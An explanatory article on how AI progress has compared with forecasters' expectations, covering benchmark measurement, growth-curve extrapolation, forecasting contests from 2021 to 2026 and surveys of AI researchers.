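# The pace of AI progress: how it has compared with expectations, and how far its trend can be extrapolated

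## What it means to plot machine intelligence against time

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that require thought when people do them, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Researchers track its progress mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks they use to score and compare AI systems. The frontier is the best performance that any system has reached by a given date. Companies that build data centres and governments that write rules want to know where the frontier will be in five or ten years, and forecasters try to predict this using surveys, tournaments and curves fitted to past results.

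People often claim in public discussion that AI is advancing faster than anyone expected. Another common claim is that a graph can show AI's future by plotting machine intelligence, or "digital intelligence", against time, fitting a curve, and extrapolating, which means extending the curve beyond the last data point.

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has made the first claim for years. At the SXSW festival in Austin, he called AI "capable of vastly more than almost anyone knows" and said its rate of improvement was exponential (SXSW, 2018). In a post that appears in QOSHE's *Elon Musk Warns AI Advancing Far Faster Than Most Realize* (2026), he said progress is faster than people realise "even within Silicon Valley". Testing this claim requires specifying whose expectations are meant, since an engineer at an AI company and a member of the public may have expected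 quite different things.

The second claim can't be attributed to anyone with confidence, though some of its vocabulary comes from Musk. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says that AI is "just digital intelligence" and will exceed biological intelligence by a substantial margin as algorithms and hardware improve. He is predicting which of two quantities will be larger, but he gives no graph and no way of measuring either one.

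In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser defended forecasting AI progress by extending past trends. He argued that people see current AI systems make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do the job or that progress has stalled. He compared them to people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because case counts were still small, even though they were doubling steadily. Measured AI performance had also risen steadily for years, and he thought it would be surprising if the rise stopped now. He therefore considered it sensible to forecast that the trend would continue, and argued that someone extending straight lines on graphs would make better predictions than most experts, including AI specialists. His forecasts included AI systems working on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

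The comparison with an epidemic supports him only over short periods. If 1,000 infections doubled every three days, the count would pass a trillion after 90 days, which is over a hundred times the number of people alive. Extending such a line can give an excellent forecast for a fortnight, but not for three months. A straight line doesn't show where it will bend, so the dispute is about how long a given trend will last and what might stop it.

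The two claims can conflict. If experts already expect the trend to continue, progress can exceed their expectations only by departing from the trend, which would mean that the extrapolation failed. Both claims can be true only if experts expect progress to fall short of the trend, as Schrittwieser believes most do.

### The vertical axis

Machine intelligence is hard to plot against time because intelligence has no natural unit. Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but nobody knows how to add one amount of intelligence to another, and a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

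Musk once said on stage that AI was "getting 10 times better each year," which compounds to the 10,000-fold improvement he predicted over four years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such forecasts, objected that Musk never named a measure. Marcus added that OpenAI's own data did not show its o1 model to be 100 times better than the older GPT-4.

The unit also determines the shape of the curve. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly one year, its successor 99% the next, and a third system 99.9% the year after. On a graph of accuracy, progress has nearly stopped, with a gain of nine percentage points followed by a gain of less than one. But the number of questions per error rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, a tenfold gain every year. Calling AI progress exponential is therefore a testable claim only if the unit is specified.

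Forecasters use four substitutes for the missing unit of intelligence. The easiest to count is computing power. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reprints remarks from April 2024 in which Musk said AI hardware was growing by a factor of ten a year or faster. He said "if you look at that curve it looks insane", then immediately guessed when AI would be smarter than any human. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk counted intelligence in "petawatts", a unit of power, and DailyO quotes him on the growing "ratio of digital to biological compute".

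All of these measure what goes into AI. Watts are a loose measure, because a more efficient chip does more calculations with the same power, and even an exact count of calculations wouldn't show what a system can do with them. The trend is still useful. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count growth in computing power among the inputs with real predictive value, because it follows from the economics of hardware. Language models drafted the text of their study for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under the researchers' direction.

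Benchmark scores measure output, but they cannot exceed 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its maximum, and it then no longer shows progress. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores do not continue the old trend line. Second Thoughts' newsletter essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have told from that graph that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Nobody can forecast 2035 scores on a test hard enough for that year's systems, because that test does not exist yet.

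A latent ability score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoids saturation because it is a single underlying quantity estimated from many overlapping benchmarks, roughly as examiners can rank pupils who took different exams. The size of one point on the scale is a convention.

The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by task length, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. Because length is measured in minutes, "twice as long" has a clear meaning, although a task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard. Second Thoughts supports the scale because any task can be placed on it, but warns against assuming that one trend holds for all work. Solar panels have fallen in price faster than wind turbines, and AI may likewise improve faster at well-defined programming tasks than at negotiating with a supplier.

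### Growth curves and the doubling time

Four kinds of curve cover nearly every argument about how a measure of machine intelligence changes over time. In the formulas below, y is the measured quantity, t is time, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster fits to the data.

| Growth | Formula | Doubling time | On a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | y = a + b·t | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last | Rises ever more slowly |
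| Exponential | y = a·e^(k·t) | Constant | Straight line |
| S-shaped (sigmoid) | y = L / (1 + e^(−k·(t − m))) | Almost constant at first, then longer; no doubling is possible above L/2 | Almost straight, then flat |
| Superexponential | for example y = a / (1 − t/s)^c | Keeps getting shorter | Bends upwards |

On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the natural logarithm of the exponential formula gives

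ln y = ln a + k·t

which has the form of the linear formula, with slope k. This is why the people who argue about exponential growth talk of straight lines.

The doubling time T follows from the slope. It is the time in which y grows by a factor of two, so e^(k·T) = 2 and T = ln 2 / k. Two measurements, y1 and then y2 after an interval Δt, give the slope as k = ln(y2/y1) / Δt. Substituting that into the expression for T gives

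T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(y2/y1)

If a score rose from 10 to 80 in 18 months, that eightfold increase would be three doublings, so the doubling time, T, would be six months. Musk's tenfold gain each year would be a doubling every 3.6 months.

A forecast made this way is sensitive to the end points. If the second measurement in the example had been 60 instead of 80, the doubling time would be about seven months instead of six. Three years after that measurement, the forecast would be 2,160 instead of 5,120, so a measurement 25% lower cuts the forecast by more than half. Fitting the line to many data points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

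The S-curve causes a worse problem. It starts as an exponential and falls below it by the share of the ceiling L that it has reached. The gap is 1% when y is at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10%, and 50% at 50%. Ordinary measurement error can hide a gap of 10%, so data from the early stretch fit both curves about equally well, even though their forecasts diverge more and more at later dates. Choosing between them requires either data from nearer the ceiling or an independent reason to expect a ceiling at a particular height.

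Superexponential growth is just as hard to tell from exponential growth at the start, and it leads to more dramatic forecasts. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The intervals 6, 5.4, 4.86 and so on add up to 60 months, so the formula puts infinitely many doublings inside five years (s in the table is then 60 months). No physical quantity can do that, so anyone who uses such a curve has to say at what point they no longer trust it.

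### How to score an expectation

One can score an expectation only if someone wrote it down beforehand, with a date and a condition that settles it. The simplest method compares the outcome with the forecaster's median, the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Outcomes should land above an unbiased forecaster's median about half the time, so a single result above it is little evidence of bias. Five out of five would land above it by chance one time in 32 if the questions were independent. AI questions seldom are, because one strong new model can raise the scores on five benchmarks in the same month.

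The median also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Two people might both have a median forecast of 50% for the top score, but one gives a 2% chance to anything above 65% and the other gives a 20% chance. If the result is 70%, both medians miss by 20 points, but the second person was much less wrong, having given ten times as much probability to the range that contained the result. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score measures this difference. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Someone who gave 10% to an event that then happened scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 40% scores 0.36. A single score of 0.81 is still weak evidence of poor forecasting, because one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10% should happen.

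By this measure, the often-told surprise of AlphaGo is weak evidence about how AI progress compares with expectations. In an article about a talk by Musk, MedCity News says that when DeepMind's program beat Ke Jie at the board game Go in May 2017, experts had expected humans to stay ahead for at least another decade. Musk said of its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, "Nobody expected that rate of improvement". The article names no experts and gives no probabilities. People also remember the case because it was a surprise, and a fair record would have to include forecasts that predicted progress too early, including some of Musk's own predictions with specific dates.

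Track records for AI forecasts are short. Sarma and colleagues write that the field lacks resolved forecasts (those whose outcomes are known) for checking calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. When the predicted event is decades away, only revisions to the forecast are available, and a revision to an earlier date shows that forecasters have changed their minds but doesn't show that the new date is right.

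A forecast can predict a score ("what will the best result on this test be next June?") or a date ("when will AI first do this?"). A score forecast resolves on schedule and leaves little to argue over. A date forecast can use the same curve, but the same error can look quite different. On a curve that doubles every six months, getting the level wrong by a factor of four means getting the date wrong by one year. Because the curve is so steep, two people who agree on it but disagree a thousandfold about how much ability some job requires will differ by only about five years on when AI reaches it. Until the event happens, one can score only the forecasters whose dates have passed.

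Forecasting effects such as lost jobs or faster economic growth requires assumptions beyond a capability curve. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a system's capability from its deployment and from the social change that may follow. They cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median dates for machines able to outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour were decades apart. Even for a narrow skill, test performance can be far ahead of practical use. According to Second Thoughts, language models had surpassed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

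## Forecasting contests on AI test scores, 2021 to 2026

Forecasting contests are a good way to test whether AI has outrun expectations because they record forecasts with a date and a rule for settling them. Three contests since 2021 have outcomes to compare with the forecasts, and one prominent forecaster has published her numbers for 2026. The forecasters ranged from paid generalists to followers of an AI newsletter, so it matters whose expectations progress exceeded in each case.

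### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often a system still classifies small pictures correctly after someone has altered them to mislead it.

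MATH looked especially hard. The best system scored 6.9%, while the computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. According to a 2023 account in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and they expected substantial progress to require better algorithms as well as larger models.

The first forecasts came due in June 2022.

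| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they had given a 90% probability of containing the result. If the intervals were well calibrated, about one result in ten would fall outside them, but two of the four did. Resistance to doctored images was the only skill that improved less than the forecasters expected. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that safety-related properties were lagging behind capabilities.

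The contestants had also forecast scores on MATH of 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure aggressive when he first saw it, but AI came within two points of it three years early. In June 2023, the best score was 69.6%, compared with the original forecast of 21%.

The size of the first-year miss was partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on mathematical text, whose developers published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The later forecasts would still have been far too low, so the contestants did underestimate progress on MATH, but a single annual result could easily have hidden this.

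The contestants may have been careless because they had little money at stake. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, who shared a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark over all four years, or roughly $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution they could enter, so some may have looked more confident than they were. To check whether these problems mattered, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, which used software without that limit. The MATH score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, meaning the group had thought it about 75% likely that AI would still be at or below that level four years later.

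Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had posted his predictions for the contest, commented on Steinhardt's post that the MATH result would, with 90% likelihood, have been above his 95th percentile even if the interface had let him enter any distribution. He gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. The interface may therefore explain the MMLU miss, but probably not the MATH one. The misses were also widespread. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a contestant reports finishing 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two of the questions.

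Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, who had predicted faster progress than he expected. He considered himself more optimistic about progress than his colleagues. This was only an impression, because hardly any of them had written down a forecast.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts in July 2022 for the scores of June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's contestants had an extra month of information but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt made his forecast, although he had calculated that combining two published techniques should already give about 74%. The record a year later was 86.4%. On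 MATH they did better than he did, with a narrower range that contained the result. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks Metaculus and himself first, followed by two groups from a tournament described below, with Hypermind last.

Sarma and colleagues conclude from this that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while the forecasts of superforecasters, people who had done well in earlier forecasting tournaments, remained too low. The evidence for an improvement is thin. It consists of Steinhardt's forecasts on two questions and other researchers' forecasts for 2024, which he could compare only with newer forecasts. He also noted that experts who register forecasts may be better informed than those who discuss AI casually.

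His written reasoning is more informative than his rank. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total, but the actual gain was about 18. Most of what he listed happened, and he had overlooked that larger models usually also get more training data. His distribution was wide enough to include the result because he had allowed for several plausible advances arriving in the same year.

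### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran a much larger exercise with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and could then revise them. FRI announced with its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, that the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known by mid-2025.

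Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by much more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to each outcome that occurred. QuALITY is a benchmark of reading comprehension on long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading contest for school pupils.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
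| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold. Both groups gave less than a 10% chance of this happening by 2025.

These figures are strong evidence against the superforecasters and much weaker evidence against the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. AI questions are seldom independent, but however closely the outcomes were linked, the chance of all four could not exceed the smallest of the four probabilities. That limit is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters, which bad luck could hardly explain, and 1 in 12 for the experts, which it easily could.

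In the first stage, which most of them completed around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%. Steinhardt points out that they had missed the news that Minerva had already reached 50%. The AI experts had apparently seen it. By the final stage, the experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's.

Some people outside the AI companies knew about unpublished results. One person who took part in both contests commented on Steinhardt's second post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known the result of OpenAI's GPT-4 for months before its release. The people who built or tested a system may already know about a leap that surprises forecasters who rely on published scores.

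The participants were not poor forecasters in general. FRI also questioned a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. The participants also overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. So a general reluctance to believe in new technology can't explain their low forecasts for AI.

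Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much better than the typical individual forecast, but it did not beat the extended trend either. This is weaker support than it first seems for Schrittwieser's advice to trust the line on the graph more than the experts. The FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that then didn't happen, and simple rules do well on both. The questions also covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the overall result doesn't show that extending a line would have predicted the MATH score.

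The correlations between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. So far, accuracy about next year's scores has not helped identify whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust.

Some of the tournament's questions will not resolve until 2030. One was about the cost of the most expensive training run (the computation that produces a single AI model) by that year. Both groups put it at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, and the journalist Kelsey Piper argued in the 2023 newsletter post that this was a massive underestimate and that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of FRI's long report found that the experts had started much higher and lowered their figures after the discussion, apparently because they had been persuaded.

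### The AI Digest survey for 2025

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people on how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The forecasters were far from representative of AI experts, let alone the public. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch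 considers such views fairly common in the AI safety community, and thinks the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else.

Their benchmark forecasts covered skills connected with AI research:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
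| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software written in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench uses a different scale from the others. A score of 0 means the system did not improve the code it was given, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert's reference solution, so scores above 1 are possible.

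Epoch concluded that the median forecast was basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, with Cybench the only real exception. It was then using an OSWorld result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. Against the corrected figure, the forecast was almost 13 points too low, and the rise during the year was about a third larger than the median respondent expected. A fairer count is two good forecasts, one overestimate of 7 points and two clear underestimates. These forecasts were still far more accurate than the Hypermind contestants' forecast for MATH.

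The RE-Bench figure also calls for some caution, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks other leading models might have scored higher if tested.

Respondents could add 80% intervals to their medians, and about a third of those who answered did so in usable form. The result fell within 87% of these intervals for SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench, and 57.7% for company revenue. The revenue result surprised the largest share of these respondents. The figures can't establish that the respondents were well calibrated, because each one covers many people's forecasts of a single event.

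The survey's respondents had unusually high expectations of AI, but they still underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Revenue may not be a good measure of AI progress, however. The respondents also overestimated public concern about AI. Gallup, the polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and the respondents expected 2% to name computers or advancing technology. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year earlier.

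Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% to an increase for cybersecurity and 65% to one for acting autonomously, and both happened. They gave 30% to an increase from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch counts this as having happened too, and thinks the respondents underestimated how much AI could help people without expert knowledge. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025. Even if the increase did happen, it is not very surprising for an event given a 30% probability to occur.

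The AI Futures Project's post *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the survey respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. The accuracy of those forecasts is weak evidence for that date. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 were at least as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it by then, and the small difference between the groups was well within chance (p = 0.39). One year of good benchmark forecasts can't settle when human-level AI will arrive, because people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about that date, since they disagree about what the scores mean.

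### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. She submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, which had much higher reported scores in mathematics and programming. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 made her forecast obsolete almost at once. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was only slightly more accurate than the median forecast.

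On 14 January 2026 she published medians for the end of that year in Planned Obsolescence:

- a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours
- a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion
- 2% of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem

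The time horizon is METR's measure of task length, here for software tasks and a success rate of 50%.

Her two capability forecasts rely almost entirely on extending past trends. The best ECI score in January was 154 and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives 169.5. The longest measured time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year. Two doublings would give about 19 hours, which she raised to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up recently.

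By early March, Cotra, who had joined METR, considered the time-horizon forecast much too low. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the new model's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

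Cotra changed her mind before any measurement had clearly exceeded her forecast. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was half of what she had predicted for December, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 would barely have improved on its predecessor, and at the upper end it would have been far beyond her forecast for the year. Cotra gave little weight to the exact number and relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

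Her new guess also implies a much steeper curve. Going from 12 hours to 100 takes about three doublings, which in ten months means one every 3.3 months or so. She expected faster growth because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Ten people can't usefully share the debugging of one small error, but a project that would take one person a month often breaks into pieces that several people can work on at once. If most long software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, an AI system that reliably manages 80 hours of work might be able to keep going on a project of any size, with some copies managing the others. She doubted this would fully work, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task. To the extent that it does work, the measured horizon would grow faster than exponentially, and extending the past exponential trend would give too low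 a forecast.

In August Cotra reviewed ten other predictions from the January post, each about whether AI would manage a concrete task by the end of the year. She had given about an 80% chance to each of the five easier tasks and about 20% to each of the five harder ones. By 13 August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. Anthropic's models had completed Pokémon games, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. She thought AI could probably also produce a simple two-hour visual novel. AI was close to making a coherent four-minute video, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. It had perhaps done one of the harder tasks, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check,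 but several people doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she estimated that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone doesn't show this. Her probabilities implied about four easier tasks and one harder task by December, so two or three easier tasks and possibly one harder task by mid-August, about 60% of the way through the period, would be roughly on schedule. The case for faster progress rests mostly on how far AI had come in mathematics. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Two AI models helped her with the scoring.

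AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026. It closed on 25 January, and its forecasts are for the end of the year, so there are no results to compare them with yet. One of the questions is how quickly the time horizon doubles. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a play-money market on the same question. Some time after the release of Opus 4.6, its traders put slightly more than half the probability on a doubling time of less than four months and only 5% on more than seven. One trader had calculated the latest value by the survey's method as 3.7 months, so the traders were essentially predicting that the recent pace would continue.

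### Why the forecasts missed

Epoch read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written for Cybench and thought many respondents had gone wrong by not extending the existing trend. They had instead reasoned that the benchmark was hard, or that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny. Hypermind's forecasters similarly failed to use published results in their second MMLU forecast.

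This explanation does not fit other cases. In 2021 the available data on MATH pointed to very slow progress, and a forecaster who followed them would probably have predicted a score no higher than the contestants' 12.7%. Many respondents did extrapolate revenue, typically assuming that it would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Cotra extended the time-horizon trend and added a margin for faster growth, but seven weeks later she still thought her forecast was too low.

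The arrival of a new system after the forecast better explains the largest misses. Minerva raised the MATH record from 7% to 50% in a single step. Midway through AI Digest's survey, the announcement of o3 raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The median forecast submitted before the announcement was roughly 30 points too low, and the median submitted afterwards was about 10 points too high. The accurate overall median of 40% therefore combined the forecasts of people who hadn't seen the jump with those of people who slightly overreacted to it.

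This also complicates comparisons between the contests. The 2025 respondents may have done better than the Hypermind contestants because they followed AI more closely, but 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard submitted their forecasts after o3, when scores had already leapt. Steinhardt's good forecast for 2023 had the same advantage, since he made it just after Minerva.

Forecasters can't know which new method will arrive or when, but they can allow for the possibility that one will. A reader of Steinhardt's first post gave the example of LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The best score on MATH later rose in almost exactly the same way. Looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had moved would have justified a much wider distribution, with more than a 5% chance of a score of 80% or more,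 though the reader admitted that this was easier to see afterwards.

Outdated baselines account for some of the errors in the 2025 survey. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% gives 72%, which would halve the error and leave 10 points unexplained.

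For revenue, AI Digest supplied a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, as AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) shows. Epoch puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4:

16 / 4.7 ≈ 3.4

6.4 × 3.4 ≈ 22

With a current baseline, the same growth would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, while actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The outdated baseline explains about 40% of the shortfall in dollars, and revenue growing faster than the respondents expected explains the rest.

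SWE-bench Verified is a counterexample. Some respondents reasoned from the old score of 55%, although o3 had reportedly reached 71.7%. That should have made their forecasts too low, but the median forecast was 7 points too high. Many respondents expected AI companies to work hard on such a prominent benchmark and thought that scores would soon approach the maximum. The o3 score was also a poor baseline, because OpenAI had counted the best of five attempts and the survey accepted only one.

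Even the correct starting score on OSWorld would have been a doubtful baseline. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The 24.5% at the start and the 72.6% at the end therefore come from partly different tests, and nobody can say exactly how much of the 13-point miss came from faster progress than forecast.

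## What AI researchers and the public have expected

The forecasting contests drew a few hundred people who enjoy forecasting. Surveys reach thousands of AI researchers, and members of the public who would never enter a contest. It is too early to judge most of their predictions, but we can check whether they agree with each other and in which direction they change from one survey to the next.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

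The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The first survey, in 2016, went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of them replied. They estimated when HLMI would arrive if science continued without major disruption, and other researchers have answered almost the same questions in three surveys since. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and most of the HLMI dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest survey.

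| Survey taken | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Distance from the survey | Year with a 50% chance that machines could do all occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved earlier in every survey, which is some evidence that AI kept surprising researchers. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. In the previous six years, which included AlphaGo's victories and the first large language models, the date moved by only two years. But the date for all occupations, in the last column, moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, which at the time would have suggested that progress had disappointed researchers.

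The dates also depend on how the analysts processed the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 20 years. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The 2016 analysis averaged the respondents' probabilities, which can produce a date that most of them disagree with. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 35%, the average is 55%. The combined curve therefore passes 50% before 2050, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

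Survey results also depend on who replies. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% answered. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Those staff are the people most likely to know about unpublished results.

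An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had the opposite problem. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. People in the AGI group were also the most likely to reply, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

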